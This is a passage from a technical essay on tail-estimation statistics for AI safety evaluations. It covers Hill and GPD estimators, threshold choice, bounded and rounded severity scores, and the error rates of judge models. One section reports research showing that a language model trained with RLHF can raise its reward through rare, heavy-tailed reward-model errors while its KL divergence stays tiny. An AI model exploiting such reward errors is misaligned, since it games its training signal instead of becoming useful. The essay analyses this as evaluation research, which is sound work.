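Lowering the threshold reduces the variance term and usually increases the bias term. In a standard class of power-law tails with ρ = −1, the number of exceedances that minimizes the sum of the two terms grows as the sample size to the power 2/3. An evaluator who increased the number of prompts 15-fold, from 2,000 to 30,000, should therefore use about six times as many exceedances. In practice ρ is unknown, and Belzile and Davison found that estimates of it are usually too noisy to use.

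The main mistake in reading H is to treat a positive value as evidence of a heavy tail. H is positive for any tail shape, because every score in the sum is larger than u and so every logarithm is above zero. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, whose true ξ is zero, H converges to 0.26 at the 95th percentile, 0.18 at the 99th, and 0.07 even at the one-in-a-million level. For the standard normal distribution, it converges to 0.21 at the 95th percentile, although a GPD fit there gives a negative ξ.

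The variance formula makes such a value look precise. With 1,500 exceedances from the exponential distribution, the Hill estimate would be about 0.26, and the formula would give a standard error of 0.007. An analyst who trusted both numbers would wrongly report a power law with very high confidence.

The scale's zero point can affect H as much as the threshold does. In the exponential example, adding 10 to every score lowers H at the 95th percentile from 0.26 to 0.07, although the shape of the tail stays the same.

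A Hill plot shows H against the number of exceedances, and the usual advice is to pick a value from a region where the curve levels off. Belzile and Davison call this notoriously difficult, because the curve behaves like a random walk and can appear to level off by chance. They recommend plotting the number of exceedances on a logarithmic scale, which gives more space to the high thresholds.

### An early use on reward models

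In 2024, Kwa and colleagues used Hill plots to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce outputs that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model makes errors, and developers limit the damage by penalizing the language model for moving too far from its original version. They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models have the same output probabilities.

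Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail if the reward is heavy-tailed in the broader sense, meaning that its tail thins out more slowly than every exponential. In that case, the output probabilities can be changed to raise the average reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, the changed model may be no more useful than the original.

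The proof makes very rare, very high rewards slightly more likely. Suppose the reward exceeds a level t with probability 1/t², a power law with ξ = 0.5. Raising the probability of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a thousand increases the average reward by about 2, with a KL divergence of only about 0.006 nats (the natural-logarithm unit). Raising the probability of a reward above 10,000 to one in 10,000 also adds about 2, but the divergence falls to 0.0008 nats. If the reward instead has an exponential tail with mean 1, raising either probability to the same level adds only about 1 to the average and produces a divergence of about 1 nat, because rewards that high were almost impossible before. For light-tailed rewards, a limit on the divergence also limits the average reward.

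Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error and the true usefulness are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises usefulness without limit. They acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice.

To find out which case applies to real reward models, they then used two open ones, Starling-7B-alpha and a model built on Pythia-1.4B, to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes). They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences that the chat model Llama 7B-chat had generated.

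The rewards from the Pythia model looked approximately normal. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify, because their upper tail was heavier than a normal tail and one outlier in a comparison with the exponential distribution could have indicated a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 at higher rewards but fluctuated at lower ones. The rewards for the 16,000 generated sequences looked roughly normal, the comparison with an exponential curve indicated a lighter tail, and the Hill plot never levelled off. Kwa and colleagues gave these results more weight because developers start training from a chat model, not from random text. They concluded that the rewards were probably light-tailed and that this suggested light-tailed errors.

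They also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for ordinary outputs, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. Using it for 1% of outputs would require about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search could not cover every sequence, but it reached much further into the tail than random sampling could.

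The Hill plots add little to this case. Both normal data and a power law can give a Hill estimate near 0.20. The estimate also depends on the zero point of the reward, which is usually arbitrary because reward models learn from comparisons between outputs. Adding a constant to every reward would change the estimate without changing which outputs the model prefers. A plot that fails to level off is also weak evidence of a light tail, since the plot can be rough for power laws too. The search and the comparisons with normal and exponential curves are more informative. But neither an incomplete search nor a comparison with 16,000 outputs can rule out a heavy tail that begins beyond the values they reached, and the theorem concerns behaviour arbitrarily far out. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a GPD nor checked whether its parameters were stable, though both agree that the measured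 tails were light.

### Automatic threshold selection

Statisticians have proposed many rules for choosing the threshold automatically, without the analyst's judgement. In a June 2026 review, Belzile and Davison cover more than 40 and find none entirely satisfactory. Some rules automate the plots described above. Others test the fit at each threshold, add parameters to the GPD so that it can describe lower scores, or minimize an estimate of the Hill estimator's error.

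The rules gave widely different results for the Padua rainfall. The table shows some of the thresholds and the resulting estimates. The last column is the 100-year level, which a summer's largest daily total has a 1% chance of exceeding.

| Estimator | Exceedances at the chosen threshold | Estimated ξ | 100-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPD, maximum likelihood | 663 | 0.08 | 110 mm |
| GPD, maximum likelihood | 332 | 0.12 | 115 mm |
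| GPD, maximum likelihood | 100 | 0.24 | 125 mm |
| GPD, maximum likelihood | 34 | 0.09 | 117 mm |
| Hill | 548 | 0.51 | 348 mm |
| Hill | 265 | 0.37 | 176 mm |
| Hill | 107 | 0.30 | 136 mm |
| Hill | 28 | 0.24 | 118 mm |

The maximum likelihood estimates of ξ vary by a factor of three, but the 100-year levels stay within about 15% of each other. When ξ rises, the fitted σ adjusts, and the two changes largely cancel for levels within or just beyond the range of the data. This doesn't happen with the Hill-based forecasts, because the Hill method has no separate scale parameter. Those forecasts are close to the maximum likelihood ones when there are few exceedances, but they nearly triple as the threshold drops and ordinary rainfall is included.

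Belzile and Davison conclude that analysts should judge a threshold by the stability of the quantity they need rather than the stability of ξ. That quantity is usually a high quantile or the probability of exceeding a fixed level. This advice suits forecasting better than comparing tail shapes, because an evaluator who claims that two models differ in ξ needs ξ itself and can't rely on the scale parameter to offset an error in it.

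Their simulations tested how well 18 rules based on the GPD predicted the level exceeded once in 1,000 observations. They used 16 distributions, samples of 2,000 observations and thresholds between the 80th and 98th percentiles. The best threshold in that range, meaning the one that gave the most accurate prediction when the true answer was known, was usually between the 87th and 90th percentiles. For many of the rules, the most common choice was the 80th percentile, the lowest allowed. Depending on the rule, the median error was 2.2 to 3.2 times that of the best threshold for lognormal data and 1.6 to 2.0 times for exponential data.

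Larger samples ought to lead to higher thresholds, but most of these rules hardly changed the threshold when the sample grew from 1,000 to 4,000 observations. Rounding the data changed how often a rule based on the Anderson–Darling test chose the lowest threshold, by about 57 percentage points on average. The paper attributes this effect to the software, which calculates p-values from simulated data that are not rounded. Whole-number severity scores from a judge model could cause the same problem.

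Many rules based on the Hill estimator gave different results when applied to all 2,000 observations than when applied to only the upper half, although ordinary scores should have no bearing on the tail. Belzile and Davison found that limiting the choice to between 20 and 1,000 exceedances generally made the estimates less variable, but introduced some bias in the estimate of ξ when its true value was above 0.5.

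They found a few GPD methods that consistently performed reasonably well. One of them averages the predictions from many thresholds instead of choosing one, and gives more weight to thresholds that better predict observations left out of the fit. This is consistent with their main point that most distributions change gradually from ordinary to extreme behaviour and so have no correct threshold.

Software for power laws often includes another rule, proposed by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman in 2009. It tries every observation as a threshold, fits a power law to the data above it with the Hill estimator, and measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. It then selects the threshold with the smallest distance. *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (Drees, Janßen and colleagues, 2018) analyses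 this rule mathematically and by simulation.

When independent data follow an exact power law throughout, the best choice is to use every observation. The typical distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as the number of observations used, k, grows. But the distance also fluctuates, and its smallest value often occurs by chance at a smaller k. In large samples, the rule discards more than a quarter of the data about one time in four, and more than half about one time in 12. This increases the variance of the estimated power-law exponent, 1/ξ, by about 88% and its root mean squared error by 37%.

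The usual confidence interval doesn't account for choosing the threshold from the data. In samples of 100 and 1,000, nominal 95% intervals missed the true exponent more than 8% of the time. Drees and colleagues derived the estimate's correct large-sample distribution, which is not normal, and intervals based on it missed 4.8% of the time. But this correction assumes an exact power law, so an evaluator can't apply it to severity scores without first showing that they follow one, which is what the analysis is meant to test.

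The rule can also choose too low a threshold. When a power law changes smoothly into a different pattern at lower values, the rule often detects the change too late and includes data that don't belong to the tail. In one such case, the root mean squared error was again about 31% above the minimum. In simulated networks with parameters taken from Facebook wall posts, the rule kept 1,857 observations on average, while the best number was 523, and the error was 50% above the minimum. For another simulated network, the error was only 7% above the minimum, because the Hill estimate hardly depended on the threshold.

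### The apparent difference at q = 0.97

Zhou's four-model comparison shows how a search over thresholds can produce a finding even when nobody intends to select one. Zhou converted the toxicity probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, and compared all six pairs of models at q = 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Before the stability check, only one of these 30 comparisons met every criterion for a difference in tail shape. At q = 0.97, the estimates of ξ for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, and their 95% intervals did not overlap.

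An evaluator who had used only q = 0.97 would have had a publishable result. The two models matched in mean severity and TVaR within Zhou's tolerances, and their estimated shapes differed by 0.139, more than the planned margin of 0.10. At this threshold, 3% of 30,000 prompts leaves about 900 exceedances per model. With shapes near zero, the gap has a standard error of √(2/900), or 0.047, so it is about 2.95 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.003.

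The gap is significant under Zhou's planned correction for six pairs, which requires a p-value below 0.0083. But Zhou compared each pair five times, and the gap is not significant after correcting for all 30 comparisons, which requires a p-value below 0.0017.

Testing at several thresholds increases the false-positive rate even though the data overlap. The five thresholds leave about 300, 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 exceedances, and each set contains all the smaller ones. The data overlap in the same way in a clinical trial where researchers test the accumulating results five times at equal intervals. If there is no true difference and they use a 5% cut-off each time, they will find at least one significant result in about 14% of trials, compared with 23% for five independent tests.

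The correction for 30 comparisons doesn't account for the overlap, so it is too strict. Someone defending the finding could also argue that only this pair had matched in both mean and TVaR, so the other five pairs were never real candidates. The gap would be significant after correcting for five comparisons instead of 30. The p-value alone isn't enough to decide whether the finding is real, so it matters how the estimates change at other thresholds.

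At q = 0.99, the gap was 0.095 and the intervals overlapped, but with 300 exceedances per model the standard error of the gap is about 0.08, so the data are compatible with a true gap of 0.139 and also with none. The result at q = 0.95 is more informative. With 1,500 exceedances per model, a constant gap of 0.139 would be 3.8 standard errors and should have been easier to detect than at q = 0.97, but no pair passed. This is not conclusive, because a poor GPD fit would also have prevented a pass, but a poor fit would also be a reason not to interpret the gap as a difference in ξ.

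Zhou also fitted each model at thresholds from q = 0.70 to q = 0.985. Qwen's estimate of ξ at q = 0.97 was 0.008, the only positive value in its scan, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds. Zhou treats this spread as noise and notes that the apparent difference lies well inside it. But sampling error can't explain most of the spread, because the standard error of a single estimate near zero is about 0.01 at q = 0.70, where there are 9,000 exceedances, and about 0.05 at q = 0.985. Much of the variation must come from ordinary scores entering the fit at low thresholds. This weakens the comparison with a noise band but supports Zhou's broader conclusion, because a tail has no single shape to compare if its estimated ξ changes this much with the threshold.

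Zhou formally rejected the pair because Qwen's estimate changed by more than the permitted 0.05 when the threshold moved from q = 0.97 to either q = 0.95 or q = 0.99. Zhou's estimate at q = 0.99 is −0.004, only 0.012 from the estimate at q = 0.97, so the excessive change must be at q = 0.95.

A small change of threshold can considerably alter an apparent effect. When Zhou used the log-odds scale to repeat the comparison of Qwen with and without input noise, the gap in ξ was 0.079 at q = 0.97 and 0.036 at q = 0.98, although two-thirds of the exceedances at the lower threshold also exceeded the higher one. If the true gap were the same at both thresholds, the change would have a standard error of about 0.033, so chance alone could easily have halved the gap.

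## Scores with an upper limit

Zhou's threshold comparisons used log-odds because the original scores, toxicity probabilities from Detoxify, cannot exceed 1. Fits on the original scale gave contradictory results. At q = 0.95, the four models' estimates of ξ ranged from 0.907 to 1.210, which would mean power-law tails with infinite variance and, in the highest case, an infinite mean. Mistral-Nemo had the highest estimate, but at q = 0.99 its estimate was −1.01, which would mean a tail that stops abruptly.

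Many severity scores have an upper limit. Classifiers return probabilities, and judge models usually score on a scale with a maximum. Elicitation probabilities (the probability that a fixed prompt produces a given behaviour) also cannot exceed 1, and researchers who use them to forecast rare failures transform them before fitting a tail.

### Why the limiting shape cannot be positive

If no score can exceed 1, the mean excess above a level v is at most 1 − v, which shrinks to zero as v approaches 1. With a positive ξ, the mean excess would grow with v or be infinite, so the limiting ξ must be zero or negative.

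It is usually negative. Suppose the share of outputs within a small distance ε of the limit behaves like a power of that distance:

P(S > 1 − ε) ≈ cε^a, with a > 0.

In the tail of a GPD that ends at 1, the share of scores within ε of 1 is exactly proportional to ε^a, with ξ = −1/a. When a = 1, the scores are spread evenly just below 1, and when a is smaller, they are concentrated closer to 1. For ξ to be zero in the limit, the share must shrink faster than every power of ε as ε approaches 0, as e^(−1/ε) does.

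This applies to thresholds close to 1. At a lower threshold, the slope of the reciprocal hazard can be positive, so the fitted ξ can be positive too.

### A power law among low scores

Toxic completions are rare, so most of Zhou's scores are close to zero. In the 2,000-prompt pilot without noise, Qwen's scores averaged 0.0027 overall, 0.0206 in the worst tenth and 0.0007 in the rest. Half of the worst tenth lies above the 95th percentile, so the q = 0.95 threshold was at most about 0.041. The exceedances could therefore range from a few hundredths or less to almost 1.

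Power laws arise easily on this part of the scale. A small probability s is almost equal to the odds, s/(1 − s), so adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the score by a nearly fixed factor. An exponential tail in the log-odds then looks like a power law in the probabilities. As a worked case, suppose that above some low score

P(S > s) = C × ((1 − s)/s)^a,

which is an exponential tail with rate a on the log-odds scale. The hazard is a/(s(1 − s)), so the reciprocal hazard is s(1 − s)/a and its slope is (1 − 2s)/a. The table gives this slope for a = 1.1.

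| Threshold | Approximate fitted ξ | Share of the scores above 0.01 that lie beyond the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 0.73 | 7% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.06% |
| 0.99 | −0.89 | 0.004% |

The same distribution thus gives ξ near 0.9 at a low threshold and near −0.9 at a high one. The estimate at the low threshold is positive because very few scores are close enough to 1 to reveal the limit. Of 1,500 scores above 0.01, about 10 would be above 0.5.

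A goodness-of-fit test would probably not detect the problem either. The power law that matches this distribution just above 0.01 gives the share of exceedances above any score to within 0.8 percentage points, which is about one standard error in a sample of 1,500. Yet the same power law would place nine or ten of the 1,500 exceedances above 1, although no score can exceed 1.

Zhou's scores do not follow this formula exactly, since the Anderson–Darling test rejected the GPD for three of the four models at q = 0.95. But the formula shows that estimates near 0.9 can occur without unusual behaviour among the most toxic outputs.

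### Scores that pile up at the limit

At q = 0.99, about 42 of Mistral-Nemo's 300 exceedances (14%) scored above 0.9, and about 27 (9%) scored above 0.95. The classifier gives nearly identical scores to very different texts in this range. Zhou prints three examples: a fictional murder threat (0.9956), a football fan's complaint (0.9951) and a quoted argument between passengers (0.9978).

Zhou's Proposition 1 covers an extreme version of this saturation, in which no score can exceed B and a fixed share ε of all outputs scores exactly B. For any threshold u below B, those outputs all exceed u by the maximum amount, B − u, and make up a fraction ε/P(S > u) of the exceedances. As u rises towards B, the other exceedances drop out and this fraction approaches 1. According to the proposition, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ then approaches −1.

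The reason is that a GPD has no point mass, so it can't place all its probability at B − u. When ξ is negative, the GPD's upper end is at −σ/ξ, and the likelihood is highest for curves that end as close as possible to the tied scores while still giving them a high density. Among curves with ξ ≥ −1, the best fit has ξ = −1 and σ = B − u. This is the uniform distribution between the threshold and the limit, which *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions* (2023) lists as a special case of the GPD. It describes identical scores poorly, but no other GPD with ξ ≥ −1 fits them better.

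Zhou cites Proposition 1 to attribute both contradictory results to the upper limit. The proposition can explain only the second result, because the effect it describes pushes the estimate down towards −1 and so can't produce the first result's values of 0.9 to 1.2. Those values come from the low end of the scale, as in the worked case.

Even for the second result, the proposition is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because it describes a limit in which almost every exceedance is at the maximum. 86% of Mistral-Nemo's exceedances were at 0.9 or below. A uniform distribution from 0.29 to 1 would put 14% of exceedances above 0.9 and 7% above 0.95, close to the reported 14% and 9%. The actual scores are also concentrated near the top, with 9% above 0.95 but only 5% between 0.9 and 0.95. The density of a GPD rises towards its upper end only when ξ is below −1.

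### The likelihood near ξ = −1

For ξ below −1, the likelihood has no maximum. At ξ = −2, for example, the density of an exceedance y is

(1/σ) × (1 − 2y/σ)^(−1/2),

which becomes infinite at the upper end, σ/2. An optimizer can move that end down until it is just above the largest observed exceedance. The density at that one observation then grows without limit, and so does the likelihood of the whole sample, however badly the curve fits the rest.

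Belzile and colleagues therefore advise restricting the fit to ξ ≥ −1 and checking whether the estimate equals −1. If it does, the fitted distribution is uniform, and σ equals the largest exceedance. They tested R packages on 1,000 simulated samples with about 20 exceedances each. Many packages did not enforce the restriction and could return values below −1. One package imposed a fixed lower bound above −1, and two correctly returned −1.

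Zhou's −1.01 must come from unrestricted software of this kind. When ξ is below −1, reducing σ always increases the likelihood until the upper end reaches the largest exceedance, so the likelihood has no maximum in that region. The estimate is only the point where a numerical search stopped. The 95% interval, from −1.20 to −0.75, also includes values below −1, which cannot be maximum likelihood estimates.

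The usual standard errors fail when ξ is below −1/2, but most software calculates them anyway, from the curvature of the likelihood at the solution. Belzile and colleagues call the results misleading. A useful check is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which should be close to zero at any solution with ξ above −1.

### The log-odds transform

Zhou addressed this by replacing each score s with its log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), also called the logit. On this unbounded scale, a score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The transform preserves the order of the scores, so the same outputs still exceed any given quantile.

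| Model | ξ, probabilities, q = 0.95 | ξ, log-odds, q = 0.99 | 95% interval, log-odds | Anderson–Darling p, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | −0.004 | −0.134 to 0.110 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | −0.055 | −0.229 to 0.047 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | −0.099 | −0.217 to −0.013 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 | −0.179 | −0.273 to −0.088 | 0.25 |

On the log-odds scale at q = 0.99, all four models pass the goodness-of-fit test, and Zhou concludes that the true tails are light, with ξ close to zero. The clearest evidence that the transform helps comes from Mistral-Nemo at q = 0.99, where the p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.25 on the same exceedances. The improvement across the table is harder to interpret because the log-odds fits use 300 exceedances and the probability fits use 1,500. Zhou reports that q = 0.99 is the only one of the five thresholds at which all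 four models pass on the log-odds scale, and a fit to fewer exceedances is more likely to pass anyway.

Two of the four intervals also exclude zero. The negative ξ for the log-odds is more likely due to the slow convergence already seen with normal data than to a real upper limit, which would mean that the classifier's probabilities stop somewhere below 1. Normal data give a fitted ξ of about −0.09 at this threshold, close to the value for Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral-Nemo's estimate is about 1.9 standard errors lower.

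### What the transform removes

The transform also changes what ξ can measure. Take again a model whose scores satisfy P(S > 1 − ε) ≈ cε^a near the limit, and let L be the log-odds of S. L exceeds t when S exceeds 1 − 1/(1 + e^t). For large t, the distance 1/(1 + e^t) is almost exactly e^(−t), so

P(L > t) ≈ c × e^(−at).

This is an exponential tail with rate a. Its shape is ξ = 0 for every positive a, and its scale is σ = 1/a. Two models with different values of a have different tail shapes on the probability scale, where ξ is −1/a, but the same limiting shape on the log-odds scale, where only σ differs.

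That difference can be large. Suppose two models each produce 10,000 outputs per million with scores above 0.9, with a = 1 for the first and a = 2 for the second. The distance to the limit is 100 times smaller at 0.999 than at 0.9, so the first model produces 100 outputs per million above 0.999 and the second produces one. Both models have the same limiting ξ on the log-odds scale, so comparing those values would not reveal the difference.

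The odds, s/(1 − s), are a third possible scale. Their tail is a power law, because P(odds > x) ≈ c × x^(−a) for large x.

| Scale for the same outputs | Limiting ξ, a = 1 | Limiting ξ, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | −1 | −0.5 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 0 |
| Odds | 1 | 0.5 |

An analyst can therefore get a tail with an upper end, an exponential tail or a power law from the same outputs by changing the scale of the scores. The claim that "the true tail is light" refers to the log-odds scale. The share of outputs above a given score doesn't depend on the scale, because applying an increasing transform to both the scores and the cut-off leaves the same outputs above it.

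Some score distributions keep a non-zero limiting shape after the transform. A positive ξ would require the share of outputs scoring within ε of 1 to shrink more slowly than every power of ε, and a negative ξ would require a maximum score below 1. Models can also differ in ξ at finite thresholds, as the estimates for Qwen and Mistral-Nemo show, but these differences must fade as the threshold rises if both models follow the power rule near 1. Zhou's finding that ξ did not separate the models on this scale is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how their most toxic outputs compare.

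An evaluator who accepts ξ = 0 can compare σ instead. The estimate of σ is the average exceedance, with a standard error of σ/√n_exc. With 1,500 exceedances per model, a test has 80% power to detect a difference in σ of about 10%. Comparing σ overlaps with comparing TVaR, because the TVaR of an exponential tail equals the threshold plus σ.

Log-odds are a natural choice because Detoxify calculates them internally and then converts them into probabilities. But they magnify distinctions that may have nothing to do with harm. The log-odds of the three saturated completions run from 5.3 for the football complaint to 6.1 for the quoted argument, with the murder threat in between. That range of 0.8 is four times the difference in TVaR that Zhou treats as negligible. Zhou doesn't claim that the logit is the only or the best transform.

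### Forcing the shape to be zero or negative

An evaluator can also keep the original scale and forbid positive values of ξ. *Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) does this for image retrieval, where a system ranks images by their similarity to a query image. Benchmarks make the task harder by adding up to 100 million irrelevant images. The paper predicts performance on the full collection from a random 5% of it, which requires estimating the probability that an irrelevant image scores higher than a correct one. For many queries, no irrelevant image in the sample does, so simple counting estimates this probability as zero.

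The similarity score, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, can't exceed 1. For each query, Meivar and Avidan take about 200 of the highest scores among the sampled images and fit a GPD to the amounts by which they exceed a threshold. If the estimate of ξ is positive, they set it to zero and refit the scale, σ. The tail is then exponential, and σ equals the average exceedance.

This worked well for predicting performance. On the main benchmark, the average error was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.057 for simple counting. The restriction changed the fit for 10% to 30% of queries, depending on the image model. Much of that may be noise, because with 200 exceedances and a true ξ of −0.06 (the median estimate for two of the five models), an unrestricted fit would give a positive ξ by chance about 18% of the time.

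The individual fits were much less reliable than the average. For 20% to 31% of queries, the fitted upper end was below the score of the correct image, so the curve gave zero probability to an event that could still occur. Among the rarest events, the estimated and true probabilities correlated at only about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale. The errors largely cancelled because the performance measure averages over thousands of correct images. An evaluator who compares four language models has only four tails and can't rely on this. In a safety test, a fitted upper end below the severity of interest would imply that the failure never happens.

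Restricting the sign of ξ would also have been harmful at Zhou's q = 0.95 threshold. In the worked case with a = 1.1 and a threshold of 0.01, the average exceedance is about 0.03. An exponential tail with that mean puts fewer than one exceedance in a million above 0.5, but the true share is about one in 157. The positive ξ is wrong as the limiting shape, but it describes these scores far better than ξ = 0. The restriction makes sense only when the threshold is high enough for the scores' upper limit to affect the exceedances.

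A stricter version fixes the upper end at 1 and estimates only how the scores approach it. In Meivar and Avidan's test on a collection of landmark photographs, this version had an average error of 0.012, compared with 0.008 for the restricted GPD and 0.038 for counting. If P(S > 1 − ε) ≈ cε^a, the average of log((1 − u)/(1 − S)) over the exceedances estimates 1/a. Close to the limit, this is almost the same calculation as the average exceedance in log-odds, so fixing the upper end at 1 gives nearly the same tail model as assuming ξ = 0 for the log-odds.

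### Rounded and tied scores

Severity scales often have only a few levels. Judge models commonly return whole numbers, and one published study of error severity used nine levels. The GPD is continuous, so two exceedances drawn from it never tie. Many equal scores can therefore distort the fit, even when the scale has no upper limit.

Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017), in *Discrete Extremes*, measured this distortion by simulation. They drew 500 samples of 8,000 values from a distribution with ξ = 0.5, rounded every value down to a whole number, then fitted the roughly 700 values in each sample that were 2 or higher. They also estimated the probability of an extreme event whose true probability was one in 10,000.

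| Data and method | Average ξ | How often the 90% interval contained the true ξ | Estimated probability of the event, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded, GPD | 0.49 | 95% | 1.0 |
| Rounded, GPD | 8.27 | 0% | 79 |
| Rounded, GPD with half-step correction | 0.37 | 22% | 0.4 |
| Rounded, discrete GPD | 0.49 | 95% | 1.0 |

The absurd value of 8.27 is the counterpart, at the lower end of the tail, of the failure at ξ = −1. About half of the rounded values equal the threshold exactly, so their exceedances are zero. The GPD's density at zero is 1/σ, so an optimizer can raise the density there without limit by shrinking σ, while a large ξ keeps the remaining values plausible. The average fitted σ was 0.00, and the likelihood was higher than for the more sensible fit with the half-step correction.

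The half-step correction treats each rounded value as the middle of its rounding interval. This removes the absurd result, but the estimated tail is still too light and the confidence interval usually misses the true ξ. The discrete GPD solves the problem by assigning each whole number the probability that the continuous curve gives to its rounding interval. If H(y) is the probability of exceeding y under the continuous curve, a value k steps above the threshold has probability H(k) − H(k + 1).

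The size of the error depends on how large σ is in relation to the rounding step, as Hitz and colleagues' real examples show.

| Data | σ, in rounding steps | ξ, discrete GPD | ξ, GPD with half-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of long French words | 1.4 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Tornadoes per large outbreak | about 5, rising over time | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Frequencies of common British words | 22 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

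For the French words, rounding changes the sign of the shape estimate. The continuous fit gives a 90% interval of −0.06 to −0.01, so an analyst would conclude that word length has an upper limit. The discrete fit gives −0.01 to 0.06, which includes zero. The sample had 2,875 exceedances, so too little data does not explain the difference.

Raising the threshold doesn't always help either. For common count distributions, such as the Poisson and the geometric, raising it by one removes a substantial share of the remaining values, however high it already is. The continuous approximation may therefore never become accurate, though the discrete version can still apply.

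Hitz and colleagues developed their method for values with no upper limit, but a judge's scale usually has one. On a scale from 1 to 10 with a threshold of 7, the exceedances can only be 8, 9 or 10. The shares of these three values must add up to 1, so only two can vary freely, and a discrete GPD has two parameters. If the analyst treats 10 as "10 or more", the curve can therefore match any three non-zero shares exactly. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the tail follows a GPD or that the estimated ξ means anything beyond the top of the scale.

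## Tails created by scorer errors, mixed prompts and repeated samples

Even with a large test set and a continuous scale with no upper limit, a fitted tail may describe something other than a model's failures. The highest scores may belong to harmless outputs, unrelated kinds of text, or a few prompts that the evaluator sampled many times.

### False alarms among rare failures

Suppose one output in 10,000 is a real failure. A scorer flags 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and one harmless output in 1,000 (its false-alarm rate). A million outputs contain 100 real failures and 999,900 harmless outputs. The scorer flags 90 of the failures and about 1,000 of the harmless outputs. Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 flagged outputs, or about 8%, are real failures, and the flagged rate is about 11 times the true failure rate.

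Published false-alarm rates for judge models are often much higher than one in 1,000. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge models on conversations between people and AI companions. On the harmless conversations, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Mistral Medium 3. It was 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26% for GPT-5.4. Ordinary prompts may cause fewer false alarms than these conversations. But even at 3%, if one output in 10,000 is a real failure, at most one flagged output in 300 would be real.

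Validation studies can overstate a scorer's precision on rare failures because they contain many harmful outputs. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 completions. A dedicated classifier found 97% of the harmful completions, and 84% of the completions it flagged were harmful. The reported figures imply that about 45% of all the completions were harmful and that the classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If one output in 10,000 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about one in 1,600 flagged outputs would be harmful.

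The other three judges, all general-purpose language models, missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful completions. A low flagged rate from such a judge is weak evidence of safety. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer transaction agents, examines a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the known failure patterns and argues that even a flagged rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

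Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. *SARSteer* (2025) checked its judge on 500 outputs and found 43 false alarms among 314 safe outputs but only three misses among 186 unsafe ones. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused the request and then added harmless text on the same topic, such as advice on prevention. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini as judge disagreed with human labels on 14 of 200 responses, and 13 of those errors were misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited judges on 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial tests and reports that they did only slightly better than chance on average and considerably overestimated the success of attacks.

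### Correcting a failure rate

If the error rates are known, an evaluator can correct the flagged rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate)/(sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.0001, the correct answer. The denominator is zero if the scorer flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes that case when it derives the estimate's large-sample distribution.

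In practice, evaluators estimate the error rates from human labels. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. They simulated a judge that accepted 30% of incorrect answers and rejected 10% of correct ones, with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels. Their interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while the interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

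Rare failures are much harder to measure this way, because the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If people label 100,000 harmless outputs from the example, they should find about 100 false alarms, give or take 10. That uncertainty alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.1 in 10,000, slightly more than the failure rate. If they instead label 100,000 ordinary outputs and ignore the scorer, they should find about 10 failures, and the standard error is only about 0.3 in 10,000. A formula from Lee and colleagues shows when direct labeling is more precise than correcting a judge's scores with the same number of human labels. For a judge that is right 99% of the time on both harmful and harmless outputs, this happens whenever the true failure rate is below about 1%.

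With a small calibration set, the correction can make a real failure rate look like zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviews made similar points. Its classifier wrongly flagged three of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the correction turned any flagged rate below 3.2% into zero. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%.

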